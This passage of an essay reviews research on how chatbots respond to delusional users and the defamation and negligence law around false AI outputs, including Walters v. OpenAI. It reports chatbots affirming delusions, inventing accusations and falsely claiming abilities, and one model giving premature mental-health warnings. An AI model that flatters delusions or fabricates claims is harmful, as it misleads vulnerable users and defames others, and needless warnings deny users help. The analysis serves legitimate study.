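*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that chatbots are available at all hours, which may disturb sleep and encourage withdrawal from other people, both risk factors for psychosis. It suggests that adolescents may be particularly at risk because their brains are still developing. But six of the review's seven articles on AI psychosis were theoretical, so this is more a plausible concern than a finding.

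The cases involving children are few and hard to interpret. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department because she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. She had not slept for a week. Over three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The chatbot had falsely told her that her crush returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

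The first claim could fool anyone who wanted it to be true, but an adult would probably find the second absurd. The girl also had a cold, a slight fever and confusion that came and went. These can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, which her doctors investigated extensively. The chatbot's replies may have shaped what she believed without making her ill.

Many teenagers could hear such things from a chatbot. Aquilina cites a national survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, a quarter of whom had used chatbots for mental health support.

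### How models respond to delusional users

It would be unethical to try to make people psychotic, but researchers can test what models write to someone who seems psychotic. The Washington Times reported that Elaine Shen and fellow psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 psychotic statements and 79 ordinary ones. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements. Shen and colleagues found the free version the most likely to affirm them.

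Each of those tests used a single message, whereas delusions usually develop over time. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion, such as being a messiah, became more extreme. Some scripts stated the delusion openly and others only hinted at it, and models were more likely to reinforce it when it was hinted at. A model trained to challenge obviously delusional statements may therefore miss the early stage, when a challenge might do the most good.

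In late 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep and who gradually became psychotic (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). Four psychology students rated every reply.

Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated the situation as a mental health problem. GPT-4o did so only from day 22. GPT-5.1 recognised the problem within one or two weeks, depending on the version, but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised it on day 3 and advised a break on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call this premature medicalisation, because the user had reported only mild oddities by then. Each model had one conversation, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

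The most realistic test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used conversation logs from 18 users who had been harmed. Newer models wrote the next reply to each of 589 excerpts from these logs. A language model then judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviours in 86.2 per cent of the relevant replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6 per cent. Part of that drop arises because the researchers had picked stretches of conversation where the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, its rate was only 50.3 per cent. The fairer comparison is between 50.3 and 15.6 per cent, which is still a large drop.

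Progress was uneven, though. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 64.1 per cent. Results were also worse in longer conversations. When the researchers placed 350 messages before a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A company that tests its model only on short conversations will therefore underestimate the danger to its heaviest users.

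### Detecting vulnerable users

Some companies try to identify users at risk and treat them differently. In August 2025, OpenAI described changes that would refer distressed users to services such as crisis lines and send some conversations to human reviewers if a user indicated a risk of physical harm. It also estimates users' ages so that it can treat minors differently. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended role play for under-18s.

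Detection works moderately well in research. The first filter that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs and discarded the rest before any closer examination. The labelling method behind *DelusionEval* agreed with human judgements 77.9 per cent of the time, which is good enough to compare models but not to decide whose account to restrict. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, GPT-4 and Claude identified the main danger in every written case, but their severity ratings agreed least with human ratings for suicide and self-harm.

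*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds up over days or weeks and seldom appears at a single tipping point, so software that checks one message at a time may also miss it. To detect this buildup, a company has to store a user's most private conversations and analyse them together. Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's doctors, hopes to find markers in chat logs that predict a crisis. He told MDLinx that companies could use them to restrict access to a chatbot or, if the user is a child, to alert the parents. That might save a life, but it might also teach a frightened teenager to stop telling anyone, including the chatbot.

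Because psychosis is rare, even very accurate software for detecting it would mostly flag people who are well. Minors are easier to screen for because they are common. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software classifies 95 per cent of both minors and adults correctly. It would catch 95 minors and wrongly restrict 45 adults, so about a third of the people it restricted would be adults. To regain full access, those adults would probably have to send the company an identity document or a picture of their face, which it would otherwise have no reason to hold.

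Someone wrongly flagged as psychotic has no such document to send. He might get a month of replies like Claude Haiku 4.5's, urging him to stop chatting and see a professional when he only wanted to complain about his sleep. A company that cut off everyone with a severe mental illness would also cut off patients like those in the Danish records who used chatbots to feel less lonely.

### Reminding users that the bot is not human

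Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require disclosure, which does not depend on detecting impaired judgement. Horwitz reported that New York and Maine require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't a real person. In New York, the chatbot must tell users this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Meta supported a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, but the bill failed in Congress.

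New York's schedule might have done little for Wongbandue. He had a notice at the start of his chat, and in an exchange of a thousand words he might never have reached the three-hour reminder. A reminder would have done even less for Ms. A, who always knew she was talking to software and whose delusion was that it could put her in touch with her brother. Many users in the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied also knew they were talking to an AI but came to believe it was conscious. A reminder that it is not human would not contradict that belief.

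California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human. Companies must also provide regular reminders to users they know are minors. The general rule includes the excuse of obvious falsity. If a reasonable adult would realize that Billie is a chatbot, the company doesn't have to give that notice to any adult, even a confused man who has asked several times whether she is real.

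Lawmakers could instead forbid a chatbot to claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. Users who set up a role play could still have a character who says she is real, because they would know it was fiction. The company would not need to estimate anyone's age, store months of conversations or diagnose anybody. Wongbandue told the chatbot that he was confused, but it could have answered his question truthfully even if he hadn't.

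## The reasonable reader in defamation law

California's bill uses a reasonable-person standard to decide when a company owes its users a notice. Defamation law used a similar standard long before chatbots existed. Someone who sues over a false statement about himself has to show that a reasonable reader could take the words as stating actual facts. Otherwise he loses, however false and unpleasant the words are.

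The reasonable-reader test follows from the nature of reputation, which consists of what other people think of a person. Words can damage it only through their readers. A publisher can't know in advance who all the readers will be, and a court can seldom find out afterwards, so both have to imagine a reasonable one. The test protects publishers from claims based on readers who take a joke literally, as in the parody cases. It also protects the person who sues, because a newspaper can't defend a false accusation by producing one subscriber who knew it was false.

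Defamation law suits the excuse better than any other branch of law. The excuse's second premise, that no reasonable user believes the statement, is close to a complete defence to a libel claim. A company that proves it doesn't have to show that it was careful. It also doesn't have to show that nobody was fooled, which is the point on which the excuse fails as an argument about harm.

### The embezzler ChatGPT invented

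Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news website, wanted a summary of a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had sued the attorney general of Washington State over an investigation into the group. Riehl sat on the foundation's board.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened next. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When he entered the link again, it apologised and described a suit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked again whether it could read the link, it said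 yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant.

All of this was false. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of stealing from it. ChatGPT also made up the text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, named after the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb.

Riehl had many reasons to doubt what ChatGPT told him. A log-in notice, which OpenAI quoted in an earlier motion, warned of "misleading or incorrect information", and a line under the text box said that ChatGPT might be wrong about "people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had given contradictory answers about whether it could open links, and later gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Gottlieb, who told him that the story was "completely made up". Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish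 that the story was false, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, and he never published the accusation.

Walters sued OpenAI a month later. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes the ruling as resting on three independent grounds. She held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact.

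She also found no fault on OpenAI's part, because Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in its position would have done differently. As a public figure, like Jerry Falwell, he also had to prove what American courts call *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. He had no evidence of that either.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had conceded under questioning that the episode had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. OpenAI would therefore have won even if Cason had rejected its argument about the reasonable reader.

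### "In Riehl's position"

Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the sentence that matters most for the excuse, which concerns "a reasonable reader in [the journalist]'s position". Only the journalist, Riehl, had received the output, so it made sense to ask how someone in his situation would read it. But hardly any other user has been in that situation. Riehl had the real complaint and had read a press release about it. He had known Walters for more than ten years, and as a board member he knew who managed the foundation's money. He had also seen ChatGPT give what he called "flat-out fictional" answers before.

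Suppose instead that a producer who has never met Walters is thinking of hiring him and asks ChatGPT about his past. She sees the same line under the text box, but she has no complaint to compare with the answer and doesn't know who the foundation's treasurer is. The accusation would not seem absurd to her, since treasurers do sometimes embezzle. The output that OpenAI called "obviously erroneous" was obviously wrong only to someone who already knew the facts. By contrast, an ordinary adult can recognise that the crystal answer is false without inside information.

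Even Riehl's disbelief was less firm than the ruling suggests. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes him as testifying that the output was "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl asked his business partner what to do, and the partner agreed that the allegations could be true. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit in non-public files and was describing that, but argued that no reasonable user would have thought so.

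Each side picked the passages that helped it. Most likely, Riehl saw at once that the summary didn't match the document, still wondered for a while whether his friend was a thief, and then found out that he wasn't.

Cason's wording allows for that. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her as writing that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". That is a weaker claim than that no reasonable user would believe it. Someone who asks around about whether a friend stole money has not dismissed the accusation, and asking can spread it. Riehl's business partner had also heard the story by the time Gottlieb cleared Walters.

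### What a warning does to a sentence

OpenAI argued in its brief that the "prominent warnings and disclaimers" throughout ChatGPT were enough on their own to prevent any reasonable person from taking the output as fact. The company cited several cases in which cautious wording had defeated a libel claim.

Walters replied that the speakers in those cases had hedged the particular statement in dispute. In one, an investor had predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT had accused Walters without a hedge, and OpenAI's warning covered everything the chatbot wrote. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He also cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia decision under which labelling a book as fiction does not rule out defamation if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person.

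Walters had the stronger argument about the general notice. The same notice had appeared beneath the accurate summary in Riehl's first chat. The experiments on general notices don't bind a court, but they make it harder to argue that anyone who has seen one should know not to trust the output.

Cason relied on more than the general notice. In a passage that AEI quotes, she pointed out that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued. Those statements were about his own request, so they gave him a reason to doubt this answer in particular. They were less clear than a label, however, because ChatGPT had also told him that it could read the document, and Riehl testified that he had believed it could.

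If a general warning were always enough, any company could avoid liability for defamation by printing one. In that case, as the post on Eric Goldman's blog puts it, "this litigation genre is moot." The ruling doesn't go that far, and as a trial court's decision it doesn't bind other courts. According to a London reputation lawyer's commentary on the media law site Inforrm (2026), courts may also give such warnings less weight as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more.

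Walters also argued that OpenAI must know it is spreading falsehoods, because it keeps telling users that its product makes things up. Cason rightly rejected this, because a publisher who knows that he sometimes makes mistakes doesn't necessarily know that a given sentence is one. But her reasoning would not help a company whose staff had seen the sentence and judged it false. Meta's drafters had called the invented story about a British royal's infection "verifiably false" and allowed it with a disclaimer. A disclaimer on that one story might persuade an American court that no reasonable reader would believe it. If it didn't, the drafters' note would be useful evidence of actual malice, which public figures usually struggle to prove.

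### The 22 statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. According to his complaint, the statements included false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife (who does not exist) and that he had shot a man in the leg. He had complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, since December 2023, and had sent two letters to Google's legal department shortly before the first of the 22 statements.

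In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on the Georgia ruling in *Walters*. Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July 2026. Google had read *Walters* as testing both whether a reasonable reader could believe the statement and whether the actual recipient did. Adams answered that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to have believed it, and that a plaintiff need only prove that a third party "would understand" the statement as defamatory.

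Under that rule, the excuse protects much less, because a reader can understand an accusation without believing it. A parent who thinks a rape allegation is probably false may still keep her daughter away from the man. According to the complaint, one woman came up to Starbuck to ask whether the assault allegations were true. She may not have believed them, but she had begun to wonder. The complaint also says that another person seemed to believe he had taken part in the riot at the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021.

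Adams called *Walters* "inapposite" on the question of a reasonable reader. Cason had decided that case after discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so she knew who had read the output and what else he had seen. Adams had only the complaint. She also put off deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers, because she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. The two rulings don't conflict so far, since Walters's claim had also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, and he lost only after the evidence had been gathered.

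Starbuck may lose in the same way, since Adams did not rule on liability. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could possibly win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls the state's rules "unusually permissive". Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that either.

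Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 people, a figure he got from the AI itself. Google objected that he could not claim its AI routinely produces falsehoods and then rely on its output. That is a fair objection, since a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's chats, and the figure may well be made up too. But the rules are permissive enough that Adams let the allegation stand because the figure could be correct.

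### The front-page reader in Munich

A German court went further than Adams and rejected the argument from the sceptical user outright. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a scam saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked two publishing companies to unrelated firms that trapped customers in subscriptions. None of the pages it cited made that connection, and the first did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

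On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I, in case 26 O 869/26, ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising industry, describes the written judgment in detail. German courts had long treated search engines as only pointing to other people's pages, and held them responsible only after someone had notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because it answers in its own words and, in this case, made claims that appeared in none of its sources. The publishers could not have sued the owners of those sources, who had never made the claims, so they would have had no adequate remedy if Google were not responsible either.

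At the hearing, Google argued that users know AI-generated information "should not be blindly trusted" and can follow the links to check it. This is the "blameless" form of the excuse, with Google's users as the reasonable readers. The judges responded with German press law's *front-page reader*, who reads only the headline and teaser. If a newspaper makes a complete claim on its front page, correcting it in the article inside doesn't remove liability. The judges reasoned that an AI Overview is also complete in itself and that this one gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

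The front-page reader is much less diligent than Cason's reader, who has used the product for months, has seen its warnings and checks its output. He also seems more like the people who read a summary at the top of a search page. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) notes that users almost never click on the sources. Checking might not have helped them much, since the article also cites an analysis by Oumi, an AI start-up, in which 56 per cent of the correct answers in AI Overviews had no support in the pages that Google linked.

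The judgment does not settle what effect a prominent warning would have had, because the overview carried no warning of its own. The judges also refused to ban two of the disputed statements. One of them appeared in neither overview, and readers could at most have inferred it. The order is preliminary relief, granted without a full trial. Google told The Decoder on 11 June that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final". PPC Land's later article says that Google can appeal but does not report that it has. A higher court may still accept Google's view of its users.

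English courts might reach Cason's result on different grounds. Someone who sues for defamation in England and Wales has to show serious harm to their reputation, and according to Inforrm's commentary, that would be difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement.

### Selling answers that nobody should believe

The Munich judges also reasoned that AI Overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if people generally regarded them as unreliable and checked every link. Google's response to the ruling shows the difficulty of promoting the feature as reliable while relying on users to check it. Google said both that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews were accurate and that people can "dig deeper and verify". OpenAI's brief likewise presented the company as a world leader whose models top the benchmarks, while arguing that no reasonable reader could take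 this output as fact.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had earlier made the more radical argument that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never count as statements of fact. If that were right, even a correct summary would not state any facts, and it is hard to see what use Riehl would have had for the subscription he bought that day.

Developers can reasonably reply that a tool can be useful without being reliable. OpenAI's expert testified that nobody can monitor the accuracy of every answer as the model produces it, and that trying would destroy the speed that makes the product valuable. Cason accepted a related argument, writing that if knowing a model can make mistakes were enough to make its developer negligent, no company could operate one, however careful it was.

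The strength of this reply depends on how easily the user can check the chatbot's answer. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot writes, and Riehl could compare the summary with a complaint he already had. For them, a tool that is often wrong may still save time. But someone who asks whether a publisher is running a scam has nothing to compare the answer with.

A reader can also reasonably believe a source that is usually right. In Oumi's analysis, AI Overviews answered 91 per cent of questions correctly. A reader who knew only that figure would have good grounds for thinking any particular answer true, and would learn nothing new from a notice that AI can make mistakes. Similarly, people know that newspapers print errors, but they still take a report that a treasurer stole money as a statement of fact.

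The reply does show that a careful company can publish a falsehood. Defamation law already allows for that through its fault requirement, so a developer can argue that it took proper care without also claiming that nobody should have believed its product. This was OpenAI's stronger ground in *Walters*. The argument about meaning works best when the words themselves are absurd. If ChatGPT had written that Walters embezzled the moon, he would have had no case, with or without a warning.

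### The person who asked

The people who sued here, like those in the parody cases, were the subjects of the false statements, not readers who had relied on them. Delaware's definition of defamation requires the statement to refer to the plaintiff, and the crystal answer refers to nobody. A patient who believed it and gave up chemotherapy could not sue for libel, even if a reasonable reader would also have believed it.

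Defamation law also treats late disbelief as almost as good as immediate disbelief. Riehl suspected his friend Walters for part of an afternoon, but one telephone call ended his suspicion, and Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. But if a patient takes three months to learn that doctors don't use quartz, his tumour may have grown by then.

These remedies also do not help the user. The Munich order stops Google from repeating the claims about the publishers, but it does nothing for a customer who cancelled a magazine he liked because Google had told him it was a scam. Whether such a customer, or a patient, has a legal claim of his own depends on what the company owed its users, which a libel court has no reason to decide.

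## The reasonable person in negligence and product liability

A patient who gave up chemotherapy because of the crystal answer would probably sue the company for *negligence*, which means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The company might reply that no reasonable person would have believed its chatbot. That reply could win a libel case, but in a negligence case courts use the reasonable person first to judge the defendant. They would ask what a reasonable developer would have done about such an answer, and a reasonable developer knows that some users will believe things that a reasonable user would not.

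The patient's own judgement matters later, when the court decides how much of the loss he should bear himself.

### What the patient has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements. The company must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than a reasonable company would be. The breach must have caused an injury, and the injury must be one that courts compensate, such as bodily harm. The patient must show that each element is more likely than not true.

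Duty and breach both depend on what the company could foresee, because nobody has to guard against a danger that a careful person in their place would not have anticipated. A defender can still argue that the answer was obviously false, but must claim that no reasonable developer would expect *any* user to believe it. That is a much stronger claim, and it is awkward for a company like OpenAI, which has published estimates of how many of its users may be psychotic.

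An English appeal court said that pedestrians who don't watch the road also have a right to some care, in a decision that Estates Gazette reported. The court saw no contradiction in finding that the victim should have noticed a hazard and that the defendants should have dealt with it. But it criticised the trial judge for overlooking that some foreseeable risks require no action.

A victim's carelessness once defeated his claim completely. Most American states now apply *comparative fault*, which reduces his damages by his share of the blame. If a jury valued the patient's injury at $1 million and put 40 per cent of the blame on him for trusting the answer, he would receive $600,000. At 60 per cent, he would receive $400,000 in California or New York and nothing in many other states. A defendant can therefore still win a negligence case by arguing that the answer was obviously false, but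 only if that argument persuades the jury to put enough of the blame on the victim.

### The barge that sank

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944, several barges broke away from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted their lines. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

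In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that she will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

The right-hand side is an expected harm. In the earlier illustration with invented rates, about 62 people a year acted on the crystal answer. Suppose their average loss is worth $10,000, because most use the crystals alongside hospital treatment and only a few give up chemotherapy. The expected loss is then $620,000 a year. Even if enforcing a rule against such answers took $50,000 of staff time a year, and wrongly blocked answers cost users another $100,000, the company would be negligent not to have the rule.

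Both sides of the formula have to cover the same people. A company would be wrong to compare the expected loss for a single user, about a twentieth of a cent a year, with the $150,000 it would take to protect everybody, which would make the precaution look absurd. Divided among 1.2 billion users, the precaution costs roughly an eightieth of a cent each, which is still less than the expected loss.

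Whether courts should add up the risk to all users is still contested. The usual argument for doing so is that one precaution protects everybody, so its benefit to everybody should count. A railway deciding whether to fence a crossing would be foolish to consider only one pedestrian. But a negligence suit is between two parties, and it seems odd that a patient's rights should depend on how many strangers use the same chatbot. Adding up risks also lets many trivial losses outweigh anything, and some courts avoid this by disregarding very unlikely injuries before they weigh costs.

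Hand might not have minded the disagreement, because he offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief" and put no numbers into it. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour, the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Hand also applied the formula to the injured party. The company whose attendant had gone ashore was suing over its own lost barge, and because of his absence it could recover only two thirds of the damages from the sinking. The same reasoning can count against the patient. Asking an oncologist about quartz takes a minute, and giving up chemotherapy on bad advice can shorten a life, so a patient who could easily have asked was careless. This is probably the best legal argument for blaming the user, but it assumes he could see the need to ask.

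### Victims who fall short of the standard

Courts make some allowance for people who can't meet the ordinary standard. The usual guide is the *Restatements*, the American Law Institute's summaries of American case law, which judges often follow but don't have to. The Second Restatement of Torts dates from 1965, and the relevant part of the Third from 2010.

Under both the Second and Third Restatements of Torts, courts compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The Third treats children under five as incapable of negligence. Courts compare an adult with a physical disability to a reasonable person with the same disability, so a blind man isn't careless merely because he failed to see something.

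Courts make less allowance for mental disability. If a man with psychosis injures someone else, they hold him to the standard of a person in good mental health. The traditional reasons are that mental illness is hard to measure and easy to fake, and that his victim deserves compensation either way. The last reason doesn't apply when he is the one hurt. The Second Restatement therefore exempted an "insane person" from the ordinary standard of care for his own safety. The Third generally applies the ordinary standard even then, though many courts have been more lenient with injured patients. He might therefore recover his full loss in one state and only part of it in another.

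If Thongbue Wongbandue's family sued and a court followed the Third Restatement strictly, it would disregard the damage a stroke had done to his judgement and ask whether an ordinary adult would have set out to meet Billie. A 13-year-old who believed Billie was real would be held to a lower standard, because the court would compare her with other 13-year-olds. Meta offered its chatbots to users of that age, so when the user is 13, "no reasonable user would believe this" has to mean that no reasonable 13-year-old would.

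These rules determine the victim's share of the blame, but a victim's disability can also affect what the defendant should have done. Casemine's *Haley v. London Electricity Board* summarises a 1964 House of Lords case in which workmen digging a trench in a London pavement had laid a long-handled tool across the path to keep people away. The tool sloped from a few inches above the ground to about two feet. Haley, a blind man walking to his bus, passed his white cane over the handle, tripped and lost his hearing in the fall.

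The electricity board argued that it owed a duty only to able-bodied pedestrians, since otherwise it would have to prepare for every conceivable infirmity. The judges disagreed. Statistics and everyday experience showed that blind people often used London's pavements, and a light two-foot fence of the kind the Post Office already used would have protected Haley. The judges distinguished blindness from rare conditions that nobody would expect.

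A defendant who knows about a particular person's weakness has to take more care with that person. In an earlier English case, an employer should have given goggles to a worker it knew had only one good eye, though it did not have to give them to everyone doing the same job. A chatbot company seldom knows about its users' weaknesses, but some users tell the chatbot about their illnesses, as Wongbandue did. It is unsettled whether a company knows something merely because a user typed it into the chatbot.

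### Thin skulls

People who argue for protecting vulnerable users sometimes cite the *eggshell-skull rule*, which makes a negligent person liable for the full extent of an injury, however fragile the victim was. A careless driver who knocks down a cyclist with an unusually thin skull has to pay for the fracture, even if anyone else would only have been bruised.

The rule governs how much a negligent defendant has to pay, not whether he was negligent. If the driver was going slowly and watching the road, the thin skull doesn't make him liable. Nor does the rule show that a company should have anticipated its most credulous user. The patient has to prove that from foreseeability and the burden of precautions, as Haley did.

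Once he has proved it, the rule can matter a great deal. Suppose a company carelessly lets its chatbot confirm users' suspicions about their neighbours. Most users who believe it lose a friendship, but one with a history of psychotic episodes spends a month in hospital. American courts generally apply the rule to mental as well as physical frailty, so the company couldn't escape liability for the hospital stay by showing that a healthier user wouldn't have needed one. It could still argue that he would have relapsed anyway, and if the chatbot only worsened an existing illness, the company would generally pay only for the worsening.

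### Sharp knives

In the United States, someone injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness, under a rule called *strict product liability*. A product can be defective because the maker assembled it badly, designed it badly or failed to warn about a danger.

The third kind of defect has an exception that resembles the excuse, called the *obvious-danger rule*. A maker doesn't have to warn about a danger that ordinary users already recognise, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. In 2003 a federal judge in New York relied on the rule when customers blamed McDonald's for their obesity, because it was widely known that fast food was high in fat. The rule mainly limits the duty to warn. If a machine is obviously dangerous, most American courts will still consider whether the maker should have fitted a guard.

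An obviously false sentence differs from an obviously sharp knife in who gets hurt. Most people who cut themselves knew the knife was sharp and were more careful because of it, but most people misled by a false sentence didn't know it was false, so its being obvious to others didn't protect them. A knife also has to be sharp to be useful, whereas an answer about cancer treatment can be useful without being false.

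The tool across the London pavement is a better comparison. It alerted sighted pedestrians to a trench, but a blind man fell over it.

The patient might still lose a claim that the company should have warned him, because courts ask what ordinary users recognise. He would do better to challenge the answer itself. Makers must also allow for *foreseeable misuse*, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. OpenAI says in its terms that its products aren't for diagnosis or treatment, but medical questions are still foreseeable. According to a complaint that users' lawyers filed in July 2026, the company has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice.

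### How small a minority counts

American courts have also dealt with products that are harmless to nearly everyone but injure a few people. Many of these cases involved allergies, and two involved aluminium sulphate, an ingredient that stops sweating by closing the pores.

Florence Wright had used a deodorant called Arrid for about five years when it gave her a rash in June 1951. She stopped for several months, tried it again without trouble, and then developed severe dermatitis. The manufacturer had advertised Arrid as "safe" and "harmless". Over four years, the company had received 373 complaints of irritated skin and sold more than 82 million jars. The trial judge thought the proportion of complaints was too small to require a warning.

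In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), Judge Waterman sent the case back, writing that duties to warn "are not, in all cases, measured by solely quantitative standards". The trial judge should also have considered how serious the injury could be, how easily the maker could have put a warning on the label and how much more it knew than its customers. Waterman did not accept that Wright was at fault for using Arrid again, since she could hardly have accepted a risk that nobody had explained to her. He left open whether the company was liable.

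New York's Appellate Division gave numbers more weight in *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink Products Corp* (1964). A 19-year-old woman had reacted to a spray called Etiquet, whose label listed aluminium sulphate and described the spray as safe for "normal skin". About one customer in 150,000 had complained of a reaction. The court held that a maker must warn if a "substantial number" of people are allergic to an ingredient, but owes no special warning to a "microscopic fraction" of its customers.

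The rate of complaints was lower in Wright's case than in Kaempfe's, at one for every 220,000 jars. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because one customer may buy many jars, but they show that courts have not agreed on a proportion below which a maker can ignore a danger. The proportion also depends heavily on the group with which courts compare the victims, as in the illustration's invented figures for the crystal answer.

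| | Number affected | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrid | 373 complaints | 82 million jars | 1 in 220,000 |
| Etiquet | Not stated | Customers in 1956 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Crystal answer | 62 a year | 1.2 billion users | 1 in 19 million |
| Crystal answer | 62 a year | 62,400 people who see it | 1 in 1,000 |

The people who act on the crystal answer are far rarer among all users than allergic customers were among Etiquet's, but among users who see the answer, they are 150 times as common as those customers. The second comparison seems fairer because every customer in the deodorant cases had put the ingredient on her skin, whereas very few of a chatbot's users ever see the sentence about quartz. A defender would have to show that far fewer than one reader in a thousand acts on it.

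Among 1.2 billion users, the New York court's proportion of one in 150,000 would be 8,000 people. A judge would be unlikely to call their injuries microscopic if the company had known about them and could have prevented them in a minute.

Waterman also thought that a company probably didn't have to change a formula that was safe for "the overwhelming majority", though it might have to warn the rest. That makes sense for a deodorant, because the aluminium sulphate stops the sweat and adding a warning to the label is cheap. The falsehood in the crystal answer, by contrast, doesn't benefit the majority, and a general warning does little for the people who believe it, so changing the answer is the easier and more useful precaution.

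### The mushroom guide

The patient's injury came from information, which is a bigger obstacle to his claim than the obviousness of the error. In 1988, two people picked wild mushrooms, relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify the safe ones. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, alleging that the book misdescribed some of the deadliest species.

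The plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) lost. Judge Joseph Sneed, writing for a federal appeals court, held that strict liability didn't apply because the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. Sneed worried that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. He also held that the publisher didn't have to warn readers that it hadn't checked the book, since it had never guaranteed the contents. He listed similar decisions, including cases about a nursing student injured by a constipation remedy in a textbook and a reader who died while following a published diet.

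Nobody in these cases suggested that the error was obvious. A mushroom hunter buys a guide because he can't tell which mushrooms are deadly. The publisher in *Winter* won anyway, so the law already protects some believable and very dangerous falsehoods. A chatbot company that could rely on *Winter* wouldn't need to argue that its model's statement was obviously false.

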